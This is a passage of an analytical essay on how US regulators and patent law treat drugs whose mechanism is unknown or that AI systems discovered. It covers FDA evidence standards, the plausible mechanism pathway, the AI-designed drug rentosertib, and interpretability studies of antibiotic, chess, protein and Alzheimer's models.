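Until 1962, US law required drugmakers to show only that their drugs were safe. *Public Law 87-781* (1962) added a requirement for "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. The law defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including trials in people, that lets qualified experts responsibly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. The definition doesn't mention how the drug works.

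*New drugs*, a section of the U.S. Code, does not require a company to explain how its drug works. The application must include full reports of safety and effectiveness studies, the drug's ingredients and composition, a description of how it is made, samples and a proposed label. The grounds for refusing an application, listed in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, include that the drug is unsafe, that there is too little information to judge its safety, and that it lacks substantial evidence of effect. An FDA reviewer could cite too little safety information to press for a mechanism, for example if a drug harmed animals in a way nobody could explain.

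The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, explains that trials need controls to separate the drug's effect from the placebo effect, biased observation and changes that would have happened anyway. Researchers usually do this by randomly assigning patients to the drug or a comparison treatment and concealing who got which. Cortright's results from three people were enough for a patent on her baldness ointment, but they would not have come close to this standard because she had no comparison group.

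### Admitting ignorance on the label

A drug company that doesn't know how its drug works must say so on the label, whereas a patent applicant can leave the mechanism out. Section 201.57 of the FDA's regulations requires the label to have a subsection on mechanism of action, summarizing what researchers have established about how the drug acts in people. If the mechanism is unknown, the subsection must include "a statement about the lack of information". The rule for older drugs contains the same phrase (eCFR), which was already in the 2001 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. In Europe, companies describe the mechanism in the official product information "if known".

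The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, although its label says that how it stabilizes mood is unknown. The label for levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug, also describes the precise mechanism as unknown, but adds that the drug binds SV2A, a protein in nerve endings, and that this may contribute to its effect.

Unexplained drugs are hard to count because some are partly understood. Levetiracetam, for example, has a known binding partner, but that doesn't fully explain how it prevents seizures. The best estimate is probably still from *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané et al., 2012), which reported that 7 percent of approved drugs had no known primary target and that up to 18 percent lacked a well-defined mechanism. The share is probably lower today, because researchers have identified some targets since then and the FDA has approved many new drugs,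 most of them with known targets.

### How a mechanism can save a trial

The FDA used to expect at least two well-controlled trials for most drugs. In 1997 Congress let it accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and the June 2026 draft guidance makes this the usual route, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Confirmatory evidence can come from trials in related diseases, approved drugs of the same class, records of how untreated patients fare, or research on the drug's mechanism.

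A drug with an unknown mechanism can't rely on mechanistic evidence, and it may not belong to any known drug class either. The FDA's 2019 draft guidance had a separate heading for a single trial with "strong mechanistic support". The 2026 draft drops the heading, but Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* notes that the agency will still consider earlier trials that support the drug's mechanism and dose when it evaluates a single trial.

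The statistics of trials explain why this matters. Suppose that before the trial a drug has a probability p of working, that a working drug passes 90 percent of the time, and that a useless one passes by luck 2.5 percent of the time, which is the usual limit. Among drugs that pass one trial, the share that don't work is:

0.025(1 − p) / [0.025(1 − p) + 0.9p]

With two independent trials, a useless drug has to be lucky twice, so 0.025² replaces 0.025 and 0.9² replaces 0.9.

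| Chance of working before the trials | Useless drugs among those passing one trial | Useless drugs among those passing two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 6.1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 58% | 3.6% |

Arnold & Porter report that the FDA's draft takes into account how likely a drug is to work. The usual limit may be too loose for a single trial of a drug that is unlikely to work, and a looser limit may be acceptable when there are strong reasons to expect success.

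A known mechanism is one reason to expect a drug to work, but there are others. If an antibiotic kills a bacterium in a dish and in mice, at concentrations that people can tolerate, it has a fairly good chance of working in patients even if nobody knows its target. Laboratory tests are much less informative for depression drugs, so a company that can't explain how its depression drug works starts with less evidence that it will help patients.

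### Dose, side effects and biomarkers

When researchers know a drug's target, they can often measure how much of it a dose blocks. If the target is unknown, they may have to compare several doses by how patients fare, which takes more patients. Even then, antibiotic developers can measure the concentration that stops a bacterium from growing and choose a dose that keeps enough of the drug in the body.

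Knowing a drug's mechanism also helps researchers decide which side effects to look for. Halicin appears to collapse the acidity difference across bacterial membranes. Human mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, depend on a similar proton gradient, so a toxicologist would want to test whether halicin harms mitochondria. If it also binds iron, as the team suspected, doctors in a trial might monitor patients' iron levels. Researchers have no comparable clues about a compound known only to kill bacteria.

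Biomarkers are measurements, such as the level of a protein in the blood, that may show whether a drug is working before patients get visibly better. The FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a biomarker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company has to justify the link between the biomarker and the benefit, which is difficult if it can't explain how the drug works.

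A convincing mechanism can mislead. People with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors expected drugs that suppress those heartbeats to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which stopped testing two such drugs in 1989, about 8 percent of patients who took them died, compared with 3.5 percent of those on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, and only a large controlled trial could show that they also increased deaths.

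### What a halicin applicant would need

Antibiotic labels have a microbiology subsection, where companies describe how the drug acts on bacteria, how bacteria become resistant and which species it kills. If a company has only laboratory evidence that the drug works against a species, it has to warn doctors that the clinical significance is unknown. The patent application for halicin lists several dozen microbes in one claim. On a label, most of them would need either patient data or this warning.

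Suppose a company understood a drug about as well as researchers understand halicin, with good evidence of what it does to the bacterial membrane but no single protein target.

| Requirement | What the company could supply | Effect of the missing target |
|---|---|---|
| Composition and manufacture | The formula and the production method | None |
| Safety in animals | Toxicity studies at several doses | Fewer clues about what to look for |
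| Dose | Tests in a dish, drug levels in people, then a patient trial | Small for an antibiotic |
| Effect in patients | One or more controlled trials | Harder to rely on a single trial |
| Microbiology | Activity against recent strains, studies of resistance, the effect on the membrane | Harder to say which mutations to watch for |
| Label | What is established, and a statement of what is not | None |

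Daptomycin is an encouraging precedent. Its label states that the drug binds to bacterial membranes and makes them lose their voltage, without naming a protein target. A halicin applicant could write a similar paragraph about halicin's effect on the acidity difference across the membrane.

The patient trial would be the biggest expense. Giving infected people a placebo is usually unethical, so companies often try to show that a new antibiotic is not much worse than an existing one. If both drugs cure 85 percent of patients and the company has to rule out a deficit of 10 percentage points, the number of patients in each group is roughly:

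n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.10² ≈ 268

The figures 1.96 and 1.28 come from the 2.5 percent limit on false success and the 90 percent chance of passing. The company would need about 540 patients, plus extra to make up for dropouts. The calculation would be the same for a drug with a known target.

### The plausible mechanism pathway

In the opposite case, a baby boy known as KJ was born with CPS1 deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver can't process protein properly and ammonia builds up in the blood. *FDA leaders propose new 'plausible mechanism' pathway for bespoke medicines* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the FDA processed the application to treat him within a week. Doctors gave him three doses of fatty particles carrying the instructions for a gene editor and a guide that led it to his mutation. Afterwards he could process more protein and his condition improved.

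No company could run a randomized trial of a treatment made for one child. Prasad and Makary (2025), in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, proposed a way to approve such treatments anyway. Vinay Prasad was then in charge of the FDA's center for biological drugs and Marty Makary was its commissioner. King & Spalding's *FDA Leaders Propose New “Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (2025) sets out their five criteria:

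- Researchers have identified a specific genetic or molecular abnormality with a clear connection to the disease.
- The treatment targets that abnormality.
- Doctors know how the disease develops without treatment.
- A biopsy or an animal study confirms that the treatment reached its target and changed it. For KJ, researchers had edited 42 percent of liver cells in mice.
- Patients get better. In a disease that steadily worsens, this means consistent improvement.

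Once a manufacturer has successfully treated several patients in a row, each with a different customized treatment, the FDA would move toward letting it sell the product and use the data to support similar products for other conditions. The manufacturer would have to keep collecting data afterwards.

The FDA followed the article in February 2026 with a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). It discusses gene editing and RNA-based treatments, although the agency thinks the general ideas may apply to other individualized therapies. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* stresses that the draft creates no new approval pathway and that companies must still meet the existing legal standards. The law still requires substantial evidence, but the FDA is proposing to accept a different kind of evidence to meet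 that requirement.

In October 2026 the agency announced a broader effort to rethink its approach to rare diseases, beginning with a public meeting (FDA, 2026). Jensen (2026), in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, cites an analyst who thinks the plan may make approvals less of a "guessing game" for investors.

### Objections to the pathway

Lawyers at King & Spalding raised several problems with the original proposal. KJ's doctors had treated him under an existing program called expanded access, which lets patients receive unapproved drugs, and the FDA hardly ever refuses such requests. Under that program, the manufacturer can charge only its direct costs for an individual patient's treatment, while under the new pathway it could presumably charge commercial prices. Allowing higher prices may be part of the pathway's purpose, since few companies would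 keep making treatments for single patients at cost, but Prasad and Makary did not compare the two routes in any detail.

The lawyers also expected ethics boards to object to taking liver biopsies from sick infants. Animal studies are the alternative, and Prasad and Makary acknowledged that these can mislead.

Small numbers of patients are a more basic problem. If five patients take a treatment and none has a serious side effect, the true risk could still be as high as 45 percent, because at that risk all five would avoid one about one time in twenty. Even if a treatment had the 8 percent death rate seen with the heart drugs of 1989, all five would survive about two times in three. This much uncertainty may be acceptable for a baby who would otherwise suffer brain damage, but much less so for people with milder diseases. Eglovitch reports that Prasad and Makary thought the pathway might eventually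 extend to common diseases, particularly those without a proven treatment.

Witcher, in *Does The FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway Revolutionize The Way All Risks Are Analyzed?*, calls the FDA's guidance the first from a regulator to shift risk analysis from data to mechanism. This slightly overstates the change, because approval still requires that patients improve, but the mechanism does provide much of the evidence that a comparison group normally would.

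### Why unexplained drugs can't use it

Three of the five criteria require knowledge that the developer of an unexplained drug lacks. Lithium would fail, because nobody has traced bipolar disorder to a specific abnormality that lithium corrects. Prasad and Makary excluded diseases with only unclear links to many genes, and contrasted customized treatments with corticosteroids, which doctors use for many conditions without correcting a specific defect.

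MP20, the gonorrhea compound, would fail too. The cause of gonorrhea is known, but the researchers had not identified a clear protein target, so they could not show that MP20 had hit it. Gonorrhea is also common enough for an ordinary trial.

None of the pathway's criteria concerns how a treatment was designed, so it would not exclude one merely because an AI system had found it. If a neural network chose the guide for a gene editor and nobody could explain the choice, researchers could still sequence the patient's DNA, confirm that the editor had corrected the right letter and look for unwanted changes elsewhere.

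The FDA's framework resembles Seymore's proposal to give broader patent claims to inventors who explain their inventions. Both reward an optional explanation, but the FDA's reward is much larger, since the explanation could replace a randomized trial. The FDA also requires proof that the mechanism is real, so a company would have to find the predicted change in a patient or an animal, whereas an inventor could perhaps gain a broader patent claim with a plausible but false mechanism.

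### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs until patients can't breathe. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule, but the drug's intended mechanism is quite clear.

According to Insilico Medicine (2026), its software combined data from scarred tissue with biological networks, scientific papers and patents, and ranked the protein TNIK first in one of its searches. TNIK is a kinase, an enzyme that switches other proteins on or off, and it takes part in several signaling pathways that drive scarring. The developers' *AI Meets IPF* notes that researchers already knew the protein well. A second program then generated molecules to block TNIK.

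According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* (2026), the molecules form hydrogen bonds with a particular amino acid in TNIK, and an oily part of each molecule fills a deep pocket nearby. The company's chemists also reported a crystal structure that supported the design.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a molecule for development. The company showed that the drug reduced scarring in animals, then tested its safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

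The Phase IIa trial, a small early test in patients, enrolled 71 people at 22 sites in China. The researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient received. Patients continued their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects occurred at similar rates in all groups, although a few patients had problems such as diarrhea and liver toxicity.

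The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which falls as the disease progresses. It rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 milliliters in the placebo group.

Each group had only about 18 patients, so the averages are uncertain. The trial report in Nature Medicine gives 95 percent confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 milliliters for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo, which overlap considerably. The result is a good reason for a larger trial, but 12 weeks is too short to show that the drug slows a disease that typically kills within a few years of diagnosis.

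Insilico announced the Phase III trial in July 2026. The company again plans to assign patients at random, without telling them or their doctors who gets the drug, and will give 320 patients either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company skipped a mid-sized Phase IIb trial in China. In *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the drug will be the first of its kind if it beats standard care and changes the course of the disease.

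Blood tests showed changes in scarring and inflammation proteins consistent with blocking TNIK, the known target of Insilico's drug. This makes the lung results a little more believable. But a drug that reduced scarring by another route might change the same proteins, so the tests don't prove that blocking TNIK is why patients breathed better. Insilico still has to run the same kind of trial it would need for a drug with no known target.

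### What regulators ask about the AI

The FDA's main guidance on the subject, a January 2025 draft called *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, excludes drug discovery. It covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality for the agency to rely on. A company has to specify the question the model answers, assess the harm a wrong answer could do, and provide evidence that the model is reliable enough for that purpose.

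One of the FDA's examples is a model that predicts which trial participants have a low risk of a dangerous reaction and can go home instead of staying in the hospital for monitoring. An error could kill someone, so the FDA would want a lot of evidence about the model. The company would have to describe the model's training data, design and performance on new patients, but nobody would need to explain its weights.

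The halicin team used two networks. The first predicted which molecules would stop *E. coli*. Under this approach, a company would not have to tell the FDA how that network worked, because laboratory tests replaced its predictions. The second predicted toxicity, and the team used it only to narrow the choice of molecules. The guidance would apply if a company instead used such predictions to justify skipping an animal study.

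In a 2024 reflection paper on AI, the European Medicines Agency generally regards the risk to patients from using AI in drug discovery as low, because a bad model mostly wastes the company's own money. If the results become part of the evidence for approval, the agency expects the company to meet stricter standards.

McGuireWoods, a law firm, reports that the FDA asked for comments in 2026 on a proposed pilot program for AI in early-phase trials, without imposing new legal requirements.

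### Should AI-found drugs face lighter trials?

Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026) reports that a drug needs an average of more than $1 billion and about a decade to get through clinical trials, and that about 90 percent of drugs fail. If AI produces better candidates, companies can argue that the FDA should require less proof.

The earlier formula makes this argument more precise. If drugs entering a trial have a 10 percent chance of working, 20 percent of those that pass a single trial don't work. If AI raised that chance to 30 percent, the FDA could let ineffective drugs pass 10 percent of the time instead of 2.5 percent, and the share of ineffective drugs among those that passed would still be about 21 percent.

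However, the looser rule would let through more useless drugs in total. Among 1,000 candidates, it would let through 70, compared with about 23 under present conditions. The total would grow further if AI also multiplied the number of candidates.

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi argue that regulators should identify the uncertainty each trial is meant to resolve, and drop a trial when something else can resolve it. They give the example of biosimilars, which are near copies of complex biological drugs. If laboratory measurements show that the copy matches the original closely enough, another large patient trial adds little.

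For a new Alzheimer's drug aimed at a target that nobody has tested in people, by contrast, they insist that no algorithm's confidence can replace a real trial. This seems right, whether or not the mechanism is known. A biosimilar can have a lighter trial because there are decades of patient data on the original drug, which a newly designed molecule doesn't have, however well its designers understand it.

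Epstein and Niazi would also require companies to test any model that supports an approval against real patient outcomes, and to show reviewers its training data, assumptions and failures. This would mean much more disclosure than is required for drug discovery, but only from companies that want the model's output to count as evidence.

A model's confidence score usually predicts something narrower than how a drug will perform in patients. The halicin network, for example, had no data on whether people absorb a molecule, how quickly they break it down or what else it does to them, so a score of 0.99 could not have meant a chance of approval close to 99 percent.

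To justify lighter trials, a company would have to show that drugs from its model succeed in patients more often than other drugs do, and few companies have enough finished trials to show this. Insilico lists 31 candidates chosen for development, 13 of them cleared for human trials, but rentosertib is its first to reach Phase III. Even three approvals from ten drugs taken through every stage would be weak evidence, because a company with an ordinary success rate of 10 percent would do at least that well by luck about 7 percent of the time.

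## Interpretability as a way to disclose what a model found

Researchers have usually explained AI-found drugs without looking inside the model that found them. They relied on laboratory experiments for halicin and A1, and the model that predicted enterololin's target had played no part in discovering the drug. Interpretability researchers instead look for the explanation in the model that made the discovery and try to put it into a form people can use. An inventor could then include the result in a patent as mechanistic disclosure, and a scientist could publish it with the discovery.

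### Three tests for an explanation

Suppose a researcher reports that a network gave a molecule a high score because of one ring of atoms. This explanation has to pass three tests:

- It is faithful if the ring really drives the score. Changing the ring in the input should then change the score more than changing other parts does.
- It is true if the ring also matters to live bacteria.
- It is usable if a skilled person who has the explanation, but not the network, can produce new molecules that work.

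In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Their method of explaining its answers highlighted the snow. This correctly identified what the classifier relied on, but it was no help in understanding how the animals differ. Conversely, a chemist might correctly explain how A1 fits its enzyme even though the network scored A1 highly for an unrelated reason.

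A patent reader who wants to make new antibiotics needs an explanation that is true and usable, even if the network worked some other way. But if someone is deciding whether to trust the network's next million scores, the explanation must be faithful to how the network computes them.

### The part of the molecule that earned the score

In December 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues in Collins's laboratory published in *Nature* the best-known attempt to explain a neural network that predicts antibiotics. They tested 39,312 compounds against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and bloodstream infections, and 512 stopped it from growing. They also tested the compounds for toxicity to three types of human cell. They then trained graph neural networks, like the one that identified halicin, to predict antibiotic activity and toxicity, and ran them on more than 12 million other compounds,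 most of them for sale. A few thousand scored high for stopping bacteria and low for harming human cells.

The team then searched these molecules for the fragment responsible for the high score, which they called a rationale. Chemprop, the open-source program they used, does it like this:

1. Start with the whole molecule.
2. Delete one ring or one bond from the edge, so that what remains is still a single piece.
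3. Ask the same network to score the remainder.
4. Repeat until only a small fragment is left, by default about eight atoms.
5. Run the whole procedure again many times with different cuts, and keep the smallest fragments that still score above a chosen threshold.

A molecule has far too many possible sequences of cuts to try them all. The program chooses among them by Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that game-playing programs such as AlphaGo use to choose moves. At each point it takes the cut with the highest value of

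Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average final score from earlier runs that took this cut, and P is the network's score for what remains immediately after the cut. N is the number of runs that have reached this point, n is the number that took this cut, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1 and ten runs have reached a point with two possible cuts. Eight took cut A and averaged 0.30, and two took cut B and averaged 0.25. If P is 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B, the formula gives about 0.41 for A and 0.67 for B. The next run takes cut B despite its lower average, because the program has hardly explored it.

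Molecules that share a fragment form a candidate class. The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were concentrated in these classes. Two compounds from one class worked against MRSA, the strains of *S. aureus* that resist methicillin and related drugs, and cut the number of bacteria roughly tenfold in mice with skin or thigh infections. *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023), a summary in Nature, presents the fragments as having led to the discovery of the class.

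The fragments are faithful to the network's computation in the limited sense that the network gave them high scores. But it learned from whole molecules, so its score for a ten-atom fragment is an extrapolation. A high score for the fragment alone also doesn't prove that the fragment caused the whole molecule's high score. A chemist could test that by replacing the fragment in the input, leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether the score drops sharply.

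The laboratory results are decent evidence that the fragments are linked to antibacterial activity, since a molecule's effect on bacteria doesn't depend on what the network computed. It is harder to judge whether the fragments are usable, because the molecules in each class had both the fragment and a high score from the network. A chemist with only the published fragment would have no scores to separate good candidates from bad, and would probably do worse.

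### Explaining the network and explaining the drug

*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review, praises this work as an advance over "black-box" discoveries such as halicin. It says halicin lacked a mechanistic explanation, and cites the compound's lack of resemblance to known antibiotics as evidence. This confuses what halicin does to bacteria, which Stokes and colleagues knew a good deal about, with why their network chose it, which they knew very little about.

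The fragments explain the network's predictions but not what the new class does to a bacterium, which Wong's team had to find out by experiment, as Stokes had. Wong told MIT News that they had "pretty strong evidence" that the molecules drain the bacteria's proton motive force. The same article says that halicin works in a similar way but only on Gram-negative bacteria, which have thin cell walls. That can't be quite right, because halicin also cleared *Clostridioides difficile*, a Gram-positive species, from mice.

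An explanation of the network can still speed up research into how the molecules work, because it gives chemists a list of molecules that probably share a mechanism. If all of them drain the proton motive force and close relatives without the fragment do not, the fragment is probably involved.

### Can a fragment support a class claim?

A shared fragment is a natural candidate for the common quality that could still support a class claim after *Amgen v. Sanofi*. It would help most with the written description test from *Ariad*, because any chemist can tell from a molecule's formula whether it contains the fragment. Amgen's 26 antibodies had no shared feature that was as easy to check.

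Enablement is harder. The enrichment that Wong's team found shows only that the fragment improves the odds, and a quality common to the class has to do more than that. The atoms around the fragment matter too, as Krishnan's group found when most of their variants of NG1 failed. A ten-atom fragment can be part of billions of possible larger molecules, and the fragment alone doesn't show which additions ruin the effect.

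An applicant could do better by using the fragment as the start of a rule. They could make fifty molecules that contain it, varying one position at a time, and claim only the variations that mostly worked. They would have to pay for the chemistry, but fifty molecules is a modest number, and they could use the network to help choose which positions to vary.

Most of the 12 million compounds were already for sale, so the applicant would have the same difficulty as the halicin team and might have to claim only the use of the class against infection. If half the molecules with the fragment fail, that claim would be more like the one in *Idenix* than the one in *Teva*.

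### Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

Wong's team could present its explanation as a drawing of a few atoms. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is harder to explain because some of its ideas may have no name. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas and teach them to some of the world's best players.

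AlphaZero represents each position inside its network as a long list of numbers. The researchers defined a concept as a direction among those numbers. They took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line from the same search, and looked for a list v satisfying

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the internal numbers for the good line and the worse one. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. If z⁺ is (3, 1) and z⁻ is (1, 2), then v = (1, 0) works, because 3 is more than 1. Among the lists that work they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero and so keeps the concept simple.

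This produced many candidates, some of them worthless, so the researchers used two filters:

- They found an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one less than 20 percent of the time on positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. They required a version that lacked the concept, and this removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
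- They checked whether they could rebuild the concept more accurately from the internal numbers of AlphaZero's own games than from those of human games. This removed another 27.1 percent of what remained.

Then they turned to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the four grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The published scores are anonymous:

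| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with each concept counted once, these results can't give one much below 0.3. Even with an error of 0.3, the gain would be larger than chance usually produces.

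The cause is less clear. Unlike the software student, the grandmasters had no control group. Nobody showed other players random AlphaZero solutions, so the grandmasters may have learned a general lesson, to look for stranger moves, rather than the particular concepts. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue that players of this strength already look for strange moves.

One puzzle shows the kind of thing the players were learning. The natural move puts White's bishop on e3. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The detour seems to waste time, but the advanced pawn weakens the cover around Black's king, and several moves later White can give up the queen and come out better. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. In a second puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice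 next to White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Their method produces a list of numbers and a set of examples but no written description. They wrote descriptions themselves, but warn that these may miss much of the concept.

The result does well on usability, at least for world-class players. The study doesn't show that a good club player, who is closer to patent law's skilled person, would learn anything. The evidence of truth is reasonable because AlphaZero's strength is beyond dispute, but the researchers counted an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's. Checking the puzzles with an unrelated chess program would be more convincing. To test faithfulness, they added concept directions to the network's internal numbers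 and checked whether its play changed accordingly, but they did this only for concepts that people had already labeled, not for the new ones.

The list of numbers means nothing without the network it came from, so anyone who wanted to disclose it in a patent would have to deposit the weights as well, much as Upjohn deposited its microbe. The examples are easier to use without the network, and four grandmasters learned from them.

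### Reading protein and genome models

Sparse autoencoders are the most widely used tool for finding concepts that nobody has named beforehand. A model's internal numbers are hard to read because each one takes part in many concepts at once. The autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites them as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. If x is the original list, it computes

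f = max(0, Wx + b)

and then rebuilds x as Df. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the rebuilt list as close to x as possible while keeping only a few entries of f above zero. Researchers call the entries of f features. They look at the inputs that switch each one on and try to work out what those inputs share.

Elana Simon and James Zou applied this to ESM-2, a protein model that Meta trained to fill in missing amino acids. In *InterPLM* (2024), they found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched biologists' labels, such as binding sites, covering up to 143 labels. By comparison, at most 46 of the model's individual neurons per layer matched any label, and they covered 15 labels. One feature responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It also responded to a protein that one major database had not labeled as having the pattern, and another database confirmed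 that it does.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with the Arc Institute on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences from across the living world. They found features in the model for the boundaries between coding and noncoding parts of genes, and one that responds to viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. This last feature also responds to the snippets of viral DNA that bacteria store as a defense, which suggests the model learned something more general than a list of known viruses.

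These studies do best where biologists already know the answer. A match with an existing label is good evidence that a feature is real, but it discloses nothing new. The AlphaZero researchers similarly criticize interpretability in general for mostly looking for human ideas inside machines. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, for instance, found many familiar human concepts in the program. *InterPLM* also reports coherent features that match no label and uses a language model to suggest what they mean. These are the features an inventor would want to disclose, but the evidence for them is the weakest.

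This problem gets worse at scale. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* advertises a database of interpretable predictions for all 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants and their links to disease. No laboratory could test all of the explanations.

### An Alzheimer's blood test

Goodfire's work with Prima Mente, a neuroscience company, is a more complete attempt to turn a feature into a finding that people can use without the model. Prima Mente's model Pleiades learned from the DNA in human cells, from cell-free DNA (short fragments that dying cells release into the blood), and from methylation (chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active). *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports that the model detects Alzheimer's disease with high accuracy. Researchers expected it to rely on methylation, because others had linked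 methylation to the disease.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) reports that the researchers first trained probes, small models that try to predict a known property from the diagnostic model's internal numbers. The probes accurately recovered methylation and the length of each fragment, but were less accurate at recovering where in the genome a fragment came from. Because probes show what information is present but not what the model uses, the researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and measured how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine tracked fragment length.

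The length of a DNA fragment has a biological meaning. DNA in a cell winds around spools of protein, each holding 147 base pairs, the units of DNA length. When a cell dies, enzymes tend to cut between the spools, which leaves many fragments of about 167 base pairs. Pleiades represents lengths around these values differently from other lengths, although nobody labeled these lengths for the model.

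The team then built a simple formula that uses fragment lengths instead of Pleiades. They calculated seven length measurements in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 in all. They resampled their 81 patients and controls 100 times and kept the eleven measurements that consistently separated the two groups. They tested the formula on 25 people from another study, OPTIMA. For comparison, they also built formulas from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from. The score is the probability that a formula ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

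| Measurements used | Score on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cells of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All of these | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

On data from people with Parkinson's disease, the final formula scored 0.51, so it does not seem to detect brain disease in general.

With 25 people, these intervals are too wide to be sure that fragment length beats methylation. Testing about 200 patients and 200 healthy people would narrow the interval around a score of 0.78 to roughly ±0.05. The two groups are also not fully independent, since OPTIMA is an Oxford project and the 81 people came from an Oxford study too. Goodfire says that validation in larger groups is under way.

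The explanation does best on usability, because a laboratory can measure fragment lengths and apply eleven numbers without running Pleiades. Neither the AlphaZero study nor the protein features offer as much. The evidence for its faithfulness is that features correlate with length, and a more direct check would be to shorten the fragments in the input and see whether the diagnosis changes. It is still unclear whether the explanation is true. Goodfire warns that fragment length might track the disease or something about how the samples were collected. For example, blood that sits for hours before processing picks up long DNA from bursting white cells, so a difference between two clinics' routines could look like a difference between patients.

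The result didn't come from interpretability alone either. Cancer researchers had already linked short fragments to disease, and the team chose the seven measurements partly based on their work. Goodfire calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a model of this kind. So far it is a good lead, and larger studies will show whether it is a major finding.

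### When the explanation is unfaithful or incomplete

Several results from 2025 and 2026 suggest caution with any of these methods. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, yet their features scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained models. A feature with a sensible label may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained the same autoencoder on the same data from different random starting points, and for one large autoencoder only 30 percent of the features matched.

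An abstract reproduced by ScienceToStartup describes a similar problem in language models that doctors might use to track Alzheimer's disease. Methods that score how much each part of the input mattered disagree with one another and give unstable results. The abstract proposes combining those methods with sparse features, which is sensible but would still need checking against patients.

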